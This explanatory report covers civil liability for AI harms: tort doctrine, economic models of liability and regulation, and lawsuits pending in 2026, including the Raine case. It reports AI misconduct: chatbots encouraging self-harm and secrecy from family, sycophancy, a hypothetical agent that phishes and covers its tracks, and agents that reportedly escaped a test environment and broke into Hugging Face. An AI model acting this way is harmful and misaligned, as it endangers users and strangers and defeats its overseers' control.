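# Civil Lawsuits Over Dangerous AI Products: How Courts Can Make Developers, Deployers and Investors Pay

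## How a lawsuit puts a price on AI risk

In a civil lawsuit over an AI product, people harmed by the product ask a court to make the companies behind it pay. Most of these lawsuits rest on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay the injured person. Careless driving that breaks a pedestrian's leg is a tort, and so is selling a ladder that collapses under normal use. The same conduct may also be a crime, but only the state can prosecute a crime and send someone to prison. The victim usually brings a tort case, and can win only money or an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, which judges built up case by case and legislatures have since amended, so the rules differ somewhat from state to state.

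An AI product usually has several companies behind it. The developer trains the model and releases it. A deployer uses the model in its own product or work, as a bank does when it runs its customer service on another company's chatbot. Financiers, including shareholders, venture funds, corporate partners and lenders, supply money to both.

### From complaint to collection

A lawsuit starts when the plaintiff, the person suing, files a complaint that describes what happened and the legal wrongs the plaintiff accuses the defendant of. Plaintiffs tend to allege several wrongs in case some claims fail. When the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, their claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment and breach of a California statute on companion chatbots, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

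The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law entitles the plaintiff to nothing even if every fact in the complaint is true. A judge decides the motion from written arguments, before either side has had to produce evidence. OpenAI was at this stage in November 2026 in the suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It had asked a federal court to dismiss the amended claims on the grounds that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

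If the case survives, the parties enter discovery, where each must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. Discovery matters a great deal in AI cases because the company holds most of the evidence about how it tested its model. According to National Law Review, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California will probably ask for internal safety evaluations, messages about product plans and records of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

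After discovery, the case goes to trial or, much more often, ends in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the case. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, had settled by June 2026. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case. The loser can appeal to a higher court, which looks for legal errors and does not hear the witnesses again. Even after winning any appeal, the plaintiff still has to collect the money from the defendant or its insurer.

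Lawyers on both sides price a claim by working through these stages. Suppose a plaintiff has lost $10 million and has a 50% chance of surviving the motion to dismiss, then a 40% chance of winning. The claim is now worth about $2 million before legal costs. A damaging email found in discovery might double that figure.

### What a plaintiff must show and can recover

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. A terrible outcome does not prove carelessness, as Business Standard points out in discussing the parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to cut her epilepsy medication before she died.

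Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. The textbook examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts generally impose it only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that courts should not require the activity to be uncommon. His argument could matter for AI, which more than a billion people now use.

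Product liability makes sellers liable for defective products, including those with defective designs or missing warnings. Lawyers usually class it as strict liability, but when a plaintiff challenges a design, many courts consider whether the seller could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, which is close to a negligence test. Product liability generally doesn't cover services, and OpenAI argues in California that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

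Compensatory damages cover the claimant's actual losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages, as well as pain and grief, which a jury has to put a figure on. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter, but reserve them for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. A public authority such as a state attorney general can also recover civil penalties, which a statute sets in advance, often as an amount per violation.

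Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but they do not owe the company's debts. If an investor puts $10 million into a start-up that then loses a $100 million case, the investor loses at most $10 million. People invest in risky ventures partly because of this rule, but it also gives them less reason to worry about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

### Why the prospect of paying changes conduct

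The economic case for liability starts from the fact that a company pays for its own safety measures, while strangers suffer the injuries if it spends too little. The company therefore has a reason to take too little care, even if nobody there means any harm. *Legal Theory*, an online Harvard introduction to the economics of law, gives the example of a person who could install a device that would prevent injury to a neighbour. The device is well worth its cost, but a person who will never have to pay for the neighbour's injury has no financial reason to buy it.

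Liability closes the gap by making whoever could have prevented an injury pay for it. Because the payment comes after the injury, it encourages prevention only if companies anticipate it when they plan a product and count the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, among their own costs. Lawyers call the resulting extra care deterrence. Some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent, so economists aim for the lowest total cost of precautions and remaining injuries rather than for zero accidents.

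If a developer's model has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, the expected harm is $5 million a year. Suppose a precaution, such as better monitoring of how people use the model, costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected harm falls to $1 million, a reduction of $4 million. A developer will spend the $2 million if it must pay for the harm, but not otherwise.

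Under negligence, a court reaches this result by doing the calculation itself. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. An owner who skips the precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L. If the precaution would only reduce the probability, P is the size of the reduction. Here B is $2 million, and P times L is 4% of $100 million, or $4 million, so a developer that skips the precaution is negligent and owes the full $100 million if the harm occurs. Judges mostly instruct juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and few juries see the formula, but it captures the trade-off fairly well.

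Under strict liability, the court does not need the formula. The developer pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has a financial reason to do the calculation itself. The table shows expected yearly costs in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer's cost without the precaution | Developer's cost with it | Harm left on victims after the developer picks the cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
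| No liability | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Negligence | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict liability | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Both liability rules make the precaution the cheaper choice, but they differ in who bears the $1 million of expected harm that remains. Under negligence, victims bear it because the careful developer owes them nothing, while under strict liability the developer pays.

Who pays for the remaining $1 million of expected harm also affects how much of the risky activity goes on. Suppose the model earns the developer $2.5 million a year before the cost of precautions and claims. Under negligence, the developer spends $2 million on care, keeps $500,000 and continues to sell the model. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the harm and lose $500,000 a year, so it withdraws the model or finds a safer way to sell it. If the model earned $10 million, the developer would rightly keep it on the market under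 either rule.

Courts could in principle treat an activity itself as unreasonable, but they seldom do. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of driving, where courts check whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth making. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies this to AI. He argues that a court in a negligence case is unlikely to consider whether anyone should have trained and released a powerful, poorly understood model at all, and will look instead at whether the developer ran the standard tests. Weil thinks those tests may not be good enough for the most advanced models. If they aren't, a developer can do everything the industry expects and still leave the public with a large risk. He therefore argues that courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI development, as they do to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

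A fair objection is that a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model does but may capture only part of the benefit. If a model speeds up medical research, for example, most of the gain goes to patients who never buy a subscription, so the developer may hold back a product that is worth having. Weil replies that customers who value AI will pay higher prices to cover the liability, but this answers the objection only for benefits that go to customers.

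The formal comparison of the two rules goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), which assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and that the legal system costs nothing to run. The argument also works better if every victim sues and wins, but in practice many never learn what caused their injury or cannot prove it. In the example, a strictly liable developer will buy the precaution only if it expects to pay for more than half the harm it causes, because the precaution costs $2 million and can save it at most $4 million. Under negligence the threshold is two-fifths, because a careful developer avoids liability for the whole $5 million. If victims recover only a third of their losses, the developer skips the precaution under both rules. The incentive weakens in much the same way when a company cannot pay what it owes.

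### The cases pending in late 2026

*AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held had recorded 468 AI disputes by the end of September 2026, 115 of them begun since January. The figures in J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) imply about 85 new cases in all of 2025. The total of 468 appears to include cases that have ended, so fewer are pending. Most of the disputes are about copyright, mainly the use of people's work to train models. Investors bring a separate group of cases, and Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites a count of 24 AI-related securities class actions through September.

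Suits over injury to people are fewer but have multiplied quickly. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits in November 2025. A year later, one coordinated proceeding against OpenAI in San Francisco held 33, by the count of Focal News, a small local outlet. The plaintiffs' law firm Edelson (2026) reports 30 more from September over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight other states followed in October. Together these make roughly 70 suits against OpenAI alone, if no suit is counted twice. That total leaves out the Florida State University suits and those against Google.

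The private plaintiffs mostly allege that a chatbot encouraged or helped with suicide or violence, or gave dangerous medical advice. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also complain about children's data and about AI agents that commit computer crimes their users never intended. Other plaintiffs sue over sexual deepfakes, a growing category according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that on 12 November a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company to block their development of AI models, arguing that the technology poses catastrophic risks to humanity.

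## Choosing between a lawsuit, a regulation and both

A government that wants AI companies to take more care can regulate them without waiting for someone to get hurt and sue. It can require safety tests, ban a feature or make companies seek approval before they release a model, and punish those that disobey. The usual way to choose between regulation and lawsuits comes from Shavell (1984), who asked four questions in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

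### Shavell's four questions

Knowledge matters because a regulator has to decide in advance what companies must do. If it knows less than they do about their products and the cost of precautions, it will get some of its rules wrong. Under liability, each company decides how much care to take. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formalises this. A company that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, so companies that could do more harm should spend more. A regulator that can't observe each company's h has to set one standard for all of them, and the best one is the level that suits the average h.

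Suppose two businesses deploy the same AI model, one in a recipe app, where an accident would cost $10 million, and the other in hospitals, where it would cost $490 million. Each has a 10% chance of an accident if it spends nothing on care, and spending x million dollars cuts that chance to 10% divided by (1 + x). The recipe app should spend nothing and the hospital supplier $6 million. A regulator that can't tell them apart would require each to spend $4 million. The total cost of care and expected harm would then be $18 million, compared with $14 million if each business spent the right amount. Strict liability would lead them to spend the right amounts if every victim sued and collected.

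The comparison changes if the hospital supplier has only $90 million. It can't lose more than it has, so it treats a $490 million accident as a $90 million one and spends $2 million on care instead of $6 million. The total cost rises to about $19 million, and the regulator's clumsy standard is now the better choice. A safety rule applies before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay damages. However, Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that the state may need to threaten criminal penalties to enforce the rule against a company with little to lose.

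A company also gives harm less weight if it doubts that anyone will sue. A hospital supplier with ample money would cut its spending to the same $2 million if it expected to pay in only 18% of cases. Some victims each lose too little to make a suit worthwhile, and others never find out what hurt them. Shavell gives the example of people breathing an odourless carcinogen, which the state is more likely to detect than they are. When victims know better than any official who hurt them and how badly, it makes sense to leave enforcement to them.

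Liability saves on running costs if accidents are rare, because it takes up lawyers' and judges' time only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. But when a factory's smoke affects millions of people, proving each person's loss costs far more than checking the height of the chimney. Shavell concluded that actual practice roughly fits the four questions, with ordinary accidents left mainly to tort law and serious hazards to health and the environment regulated directly.

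### Three AI harms

The four questions have different answers for different AI products. All four answers favour liability when a chatbot encourages one user's self-harm, as the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege ChatGPT did before their son's suicide in April 2025. The developer knows, or could find out, far more than a regulator about how its chatbot talks to distressed teenagers. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball points out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main state bills in Colorado and California mentioned sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user and agree with them, which is one of the main issues in the Raine case. A large developer can pay the damages for a single death. The family may find the conversations and know whom to sue, and the courts have work to do only when something has gone wrong.

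But money can't fully compensate for a death. Shavell notes that damages for a child's death tend to be low because courts often base them on future earnings, which are many years away, and that this weakens deterrence. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* proves that when compensation is only partial, negligence liability alone gives the wrong incentives, and the best policy may add a safety standard. So there is a case for some minimum rules on how chatbots treat children, even though liability should remain the main tool. The case is stronger for small companion-chatbot companies, which might not survive one large verdict.

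An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. If it breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim, unlike the user, isn't a customer and can't put pressure on the developer by switching to a safer product. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Here too the developer knows more than the regulator and can probably afford the damages.

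A developer whose AI agent breaks into a computer system may well escape a lawsuit. The victim may not notice the break-in, or may not learn that an AI agent was responsible or whose it was. Even a victim who finds out may have no claim. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes an agent that repeatedly enters someone's database. It damages nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and guard against it. According to Ramakrishnan, tort law currently offers no compensation for that, and he suggests that courts create a new duty by borrowing from the federal computer crime statute. Regulation could help modestly. If developers had to keep records of what their agents did and report intrusions, inspectors could check compliance fairly cheaply and victims would know whom to sue.

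If a model helps someone cause a pandemic, liability fails mainly because nobody could pay the damages. A developer worth $50 billion loses the same $50 billion whether the pandemic costs $100 billion or $10 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to care about the difference. Investigators might never trace the outbreak to a conversation with a chatbot, and in the worst case there might be no working courts left to hear the claim. Knowledge is also more evenly divided than in the other examples. The developer knows its model, but a government may know more about pathogens and who is trying to use them. In Shavell's model, if companies underestimate a risk that the regulator understands, a standard can correct their mistake.

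For a pandemic, then, the main safeguard has to be regulation before release. Weil accepts part of this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, writing that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation isn't feasible. Weil proposes to address those catastrophes indirectly, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

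Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, will usually be unworkable. They say courts and legislatures should instead choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes based on the application and the harm.

### Why governments often use both

Governments routinely combine liability and regulation, although economists long treated them as substitutes. For example, American drug companies must test a new drug before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it, and they still face product liability if the drug injures people.

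Shavell's model explains part of this. Suppose the hospital supplier has $360 million. Liability alone would now lead it to spend $5 million on care, so the regulator's $4 million standard has no effect on the supplier and makes the recipe app waste money. The regulator can therefore relax the standard. With many companies of different kinds, the best policy is usually a fairly low minimum for everyone, with the threat of lawsuits pushing the riskier companies above it. Liability adds nothing if it is too weak to push any company above the minimum.

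Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) give a different explanation in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. They assume that every victim sues and every company can pay, and look only at uncertainty about the standard of care, the level of care a court will demand in a negligence case. In their model, a company chooses its level of care, x, to minimise C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C is the cost of care, A is the expected harm and R is the probability that a court finds that level of care inadequate.

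Uncertainty about the standard of care can lead a company to spend too much or too little on safety. Extra care makes a finding of negligence less likely, and a company that isn't found negligent pays no damages, so it may spend too much. But a careless company may also escape liability, so it doesn't account for all the harm it causes. If the company can predict the standard fairly well, a little extra spending greatly reduces its risk of liability, and it overspends. If it can hardly predict the standard at all, extra spending barely changes its chances in court, and it spends too little.

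The table gives an invented example, in millions of dollars a year. When courts are predictable, the developer thinks the chance that they would find its care inadequate is 100% if it spends $2 million on care, 50% if it spends $4 million and 5% if it spends $5 million. When courts are unpredictable, the chances are 55%, 50% and 45%.

| Spending on care | Expected harm | Care plus harm | Developer's cost, predictable courts | Developer's cost, unpredictable courts | Unpredictable courts plus a $2 million minimum |
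|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Spending $4 million is best for society. With predictable courts the developer spends $5 million, and with unpredictable ones only $2 million. The last column adds a regulation that requires at least $2 million of care, on the assumption that no court will then accept less. This removes the 45% chance that a court would have accepted less than $2 million, which makes every remaining possibility more likely. The chance that a court finds $4 million inadequate rises from 50% to 91%, and the developer now prefers to spend $4 million, even though the minimum is only half that. Kolstad and colleagues show that a regulator should generally set its minimum below the ideal. If the minimum were set at the ideal, a company that can choose any amount of care would exceed it,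 because spending a little more would still lower its chance of being found negligent.

The minimum can correct only underspending. If companies already overspend, it does nothing or makes matters worse. The model also assumes that the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs a further assumption, which they consider mild.

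AI developers seem more likely to underspend on precautions than to overspend, because nobody can yet say with confidence what reasonable care in training a model requires. In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) used genetic engineering as their example of a technology too new for a company to guess what a court would expect. Under strict liability, a developer wouldn't have to guess what level of care a court would expect, because it would be liable regardless of how careful it had been.

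### Should tort law come first for AI?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) starts from the gap between those who profit from AI and those who bear its risks. Economists would normally tax the risky activity, as with carbon emissions, but nobody can measure how much risk a particular training run adds. Harm from AI should often be traceable to a particular system, which makes liability the more practical way to charge for the risk.

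Weil relies heavily on Shavell's question about knowledge. Agencies understand the most advanced models less well than the companies that train them, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules can make nuclear power safe because engineers know what a safe plant looks like, but there is no equivalent knowledge for very capable AI. Regulators can make companies adopt established precautions but are bad at making them look for new ones, whereas strict liability gives companies a financial reason to look. Weil adds that regulation needs some agreement beforehand about how dangerous AI is, which experts don't have. Liability charges companies for harm that has actually happened, so they will pay little if AI turns out to be fairly harmless.

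In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the suit against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy "unquestionably warranted", but he thinks tort law is a poor main tool for governing AI while the technology and the norms around it are unsettled. Judges without technical expertise could shape the industry in ways they don't intend, and state officials may not have the expertise to do better. If states write their own liability statutes, with vague terms such as "unreasonable risk", a developer that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy all of them, which is harder for small companies without compliance departments. Frazier wants Congress to set uniform rules. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, likewise expects special liability for AI to deter its use and to favour well-funded companies over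 start-ups and nonprofits.

Ball also objects to tort law more broadly. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2025, he argues that software has thrived in America partly because its makers can disclaim liability by contract, and that judges could end this without a vote by any legislature. He compares tort litigation to a casino, where a few claimants win large sums. He would accept a regulator, or a set of industry standards, if companies that complied were protected from lawsuits. He also suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts between developers and business customers that say in advance who pays for what.

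He softened after the Raine suit, which he called the tort system "working as designed". Lawmakers and AI safety researchers had spent years on hypothetical dangers and largely missed a real one, which a lawsuit brought to light. He still believes that unchecked tort law could crush the American AI industry, and he wants both legislation to guide judges and technical standards for how models should deal with children and people in distress.

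Courts are slow. The boy in the Character.AI case died in February 2024, and the judge didn't reject the companies' motion to dismiss until 2025. Weil has a good answer to this objection, which is that companies respond to the liability they expect, not only to verdicts, so a legislature can influence them sooner by setting the rule before any case reaches trial. He defends liability as a policy and doesn't insist that judges create it. He also argues that strict liability requires less expertise from judges than negligence does. They would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, and the punitive damages he proposes would require an estimate of catastrophic risk, which he admits is hard to make.

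Weil's reply about inconsistent state laws is only partly convincing. He says that strict liability does not prescribe precautions that could differ from state to state, so developers have the same incentive everywhere to make their products safer. That answers Frazier's worry about conflicting instructions, but the cost of a given injury would still differ between states, because rules on damages vary and some states might keep negligence. Weil himself sees some merit in a federal liability rule.

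Weil has less to say about small developers. Liability scales with harm, so a small company with a safe product should owe little in damages. But it has to pay its lawyers even if it wins, and it has fewer customers to spread the cost over. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A system would stay off the market if its developer could neither buy affordable insurance nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself. Weil sees this as a useful check by someone more cautious than the developer, but it might work mainly against newcomers without a track record.

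Ball's contracts do least for outsiders, the people for whom Weil's argument is strongest. A business customer can bargain with a developer over who bears a loss, but the owner of a computer that an AI agent breaks into has signed no contract. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but outsiders wouldn't be there to negotiate it, so lawmakers would have to set the terms.

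Ramakrishnan raises what seems to me the most serious problem for Weil. Liability is supposed to work because companies know more than regulators, but it may reduce how much anyone knows. A company that studies the dangers of its own model creates documents that plaintiffs can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage it from investigating or from publishing what it finds. Ramakrishnan finds that neither strict liability nor negligence avoids this problem, and wants government or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

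The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest, and they disagree mostly about where to start. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that lawsuits won't do much about election interference or foreign developers with no assets to seize, and that they would have little effect on AI laboratories that a government had taken over. He also thinks governments should fund safety research, since a company can't keep all the benefits of its discoveries.

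Some of the disagreement is about values, such as who should bear a loss when nobody was careless, or how much risk to strangers a useful product can justify. But much of it is about facts that people could check. Researchers could compare what developers and government testers each discover about the same model, and see whether companies under threat of suit do less safety testing or publish less of it. Comparing insurance prices and the number of start-ups in states with different rules would show whether liability keeps small developers out. As rulings accumulate, lawyers will be able to see how much the states differ.

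The hardest thing to find out in time is whether smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe. Weil's plan for catastrophic risk depends on these "warning shots" because courts can award the punitive damages he proposes only in cases that arise. He sees no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare, but admits that liability would not be enough if they were.

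## Choosing who sues and on what legal ground

Judges can rule only on cases that people bring, so the pressure on AI companies depends partly on who finds it worthwhile to sue. An injured person needs a lawyer willing to take the case and a legal ground that fits what happened.

### Who sues and who pays the lawyers

Most of the injury suits against chatbot makers come from users, or from the families of users who died. Few families could pay a law firm by the hour to fight OpenAI for years, so they hire lawyers on a contingency fee. The firm receives a share of the winnings, usually a third or more, and nothing if it loses. It normally also pays the expert witnesses during the case, so it has to choose its cases much as an investor would.

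Suppose a firm expects to spend $1.5 million on a case and gives it a 30% chance of winning. With a one-third fee, the firm can expect to earn a tenth of the potential award, so the case is worth taking only if that award would exceed $15 million. If $1.2 million of the cost goes on evidence about how the developer tested its model, and the firm can use that evidence in 30 similar cases, the cost per case falls to $340,000 and the firm can take claims worth more than $3.4 million. Sharing costs in this way probably helps explain why the suits against OpenAI come in clusters. A person who loses $5,000 by following a chatbot's bad advice still won't find a lawyer on these terms.

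Plaintiffs can also use nonprofit lawyers or ask the defendant to pay their legal fees. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), Adam Raine's parents are represented by Edelson, a commercial firm, and the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit. They are also asking for OpenAI to pay their legal fees under a California statute for suits that enforce important rights and benefit the public. The public-benefit requirement gives them a practical reason to argue, as they do, that the changes they want to ChatGPT would protect all its users.

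Strangers are in a similar position to users if the injury is severe. In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son, alleging that ChatGPT had endorsed his delusion that she was plotting against him. Strangers never accepted the product's terms of service, which helps them in court.

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. If 10 million subscribers each overpaid by $20, nobody would sue alone, but the class has a claim for $200 million and its lawyers can take their fee from the total. Courts allow this only when the members' claims depend mostly on the same questions. Class actions can work for refunds, privacy violations or investors' losses, but they rarely work for suicides, because each case depends on one person's history and conversations. Judges therefore coordinate those suits without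 merging them.

Businesses can pay lawyers by the hour or turn to a litigation funder, an investor who covers the legal costs in return for part of the winnings and loses the money if the case fails. Funders look for large claims under settled law against defendants who can pay, so an ordinary contract dispute will usually attract them more than a novel claim about an AI agent. A business may also have reasons not to sue. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company in Hugging Face's position can afford to sue, but may value its relations with the big developers more than the damages.

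State attorneys general use public money, so they can sue over harm that is small for each person but large in total. They can also hire private firms on contingency, as many states did against tobacco companies in the 1990s. Most are elected, so I expect them to prefer cases voters easily understand, such as the suits by Florida and eight other states over what OpenAI told parents.

### The grounds, and how they fare in the Raine case

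The table gives the main legal grounds in simplified form, since the details vary by state.

| Ground | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure | Compensatory damages, plus punitive damages for malice or recklessness |
| Defective design | A product with an unsafe design, and harm caused by the defect | As for negligence |
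| Failure to warn | A danger that the seller knew or could have known about, no adequate warning, and harm that a warning would have prevented | As for negligence |
| Consumer protection statute | A deceptive, unfair or unlawful business practice | Refunds and an injunction, damages in some states, and civil penalties if the state sues |
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares | An injunction, and money to clean up the problem |
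| Abnormally dangerous activity | An activity that the judge puts in this class, and harm of the kind that makes it dangerous | Compensatory damages without proof of carelessness |

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They are suing three OpenAI companies, their chief executive, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors.

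Adam's parents make seven claims. The first four are for defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both strict product liability and negligence. The fifth relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The last two are for wrongful death and survival. The wrongful death claim covers the parents' own losses, including their son's companionship and the cost of his funeral. The survival claim lets them bring the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived, including for his suffering before he died. They need it to seek punitive damages, because California doesn't generally allow those for wrongful death.

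The Raines plead design and warnings twice, once under strict product liability and once under negligence, because nobody knows whether a California court will treat ChatGPT as a product. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A federal court in Florida held in the Character.AI case that a chatbot is a product. But in 2023 a California state judge ruled that social media platforms are not products, while letting negligence claims against them proceed. That ruling doesn't bind the judge in the Raine case, but a similar one would end the strict liability claims and let the negligence claims continue.

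In California, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The Raines have a strong argument on the second ground. They allege that OpenAI already had a safer design, because ChatGPT would cut off requests for copyrighted material. Yet ChatGPT never ended the conversation with Adam, even though OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence.

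The same evidence supports the negligence claims, since a company that has built a precaution for one purpose can't easily argue that using it for another was too expensive. The Raines add that OpenAI rushed its testing. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI published the second figure only in August 2025, so it doesn't show what the company knew when it released the model in 2024, but it does suggest that a more realistic test would have found the problem. Weil worries that courts in negligence cases look only at standard precautions, but that matters less here because the Raines accuse OpenAI of skipping its own safety procedures.

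Ramakrishnan would make cases like this easier to bring. If a chatbot actively encourages a child to commit suicide, he thinks a jury should be free to infer negligence from that fact alone, as juries sometimes can when an ordinary product malfunctions. He expects most such plaintiffs to find evidence of negligence anyway, but the cost of finding it lowers their settlements and may deter some from suing. Cheaper proof would make smaller claims worth taking for firms that work on contingency.

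Product liability has its own malfunction rule, which makes a seller strictly liable when a product departs from its intended design. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* warns that this rule could punish safety work. If a developer builds a safeguard against self-harm and it fails, the failure is a departure from the intended design, however carefully the developer built it. A developer that never tried to build one would not be liable under this rule for lacking it. The article calls this a "perfection tax" and would base liability on what consumers expect instead.

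The warning claims are easier for OpenAI to defend against in future cases. The Raines say that a proper warning would have led them to monitor their son's use of ChatGPT, and courts often presume that people heed warnings. But a company can add a missing warning at little cost, and the model may remain as dangerous as before.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over business practices that break other laws. The Raines point to the state's ban on encouraging suicide and its licensing rules for psychologists. They can get only restitution, not damages. Adam had paid for a ChatGPT subscription since about January 2025, so the refund would probably be under $100. The claim's value lies in the injunction, which would require measures including age verification, parental controls and quarterly audits.

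A state can do more with this kind of statute. The Florida Attorney General's complaint in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) relies heavily on OpenAI's advertising, including its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. To prove deception, Florida doesn't have to show that the chatbot caused any particular death. Because a company can avoid future deception claims by promising less, Florida also alleges that OpenAI's conduct was unfair and unconscionable, and that Altman personally directed it. The complaint brings no federal claims, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case out of state court.

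Florida's other ground is public nuisance. The traditional examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river, but states have since used it against makers of harmful products. A California appeals court held lead paint companies liable in 2017, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control its product after selling it. That reasoning helps OpenAI less, because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time. Florida will have more trouble showing that ChatGPT interferes with a right the public shares, since it isn't obvious that many private injuries amount to a public one.

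### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and so subject to strict liability, as Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Most judges start from the Restatements of Torts, influential summaries of American case law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors.

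The Second Restatement lists six factors for judges to weigh: how likely the activity is to cause harm, how great the harm would be, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place where it happens, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Severity is the factor that most favors a plaintiff suing a frontier developer, since the feared harms include pandemics. Experts disagree widely about how likely those harms are. On the third factor, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that guardrails on a complex, unpredictable system are bound to be imperfect. They are, but careful drivers also kill people, and courts don't treat driving as abnormally dangerous, so the plaintiff would have to show that the risk remaining after reasonable care is unusually large. Place matters little,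 because a model can do harm far from where its developer trained it. The value of AI to the community weighs heavily in the developer's favor.

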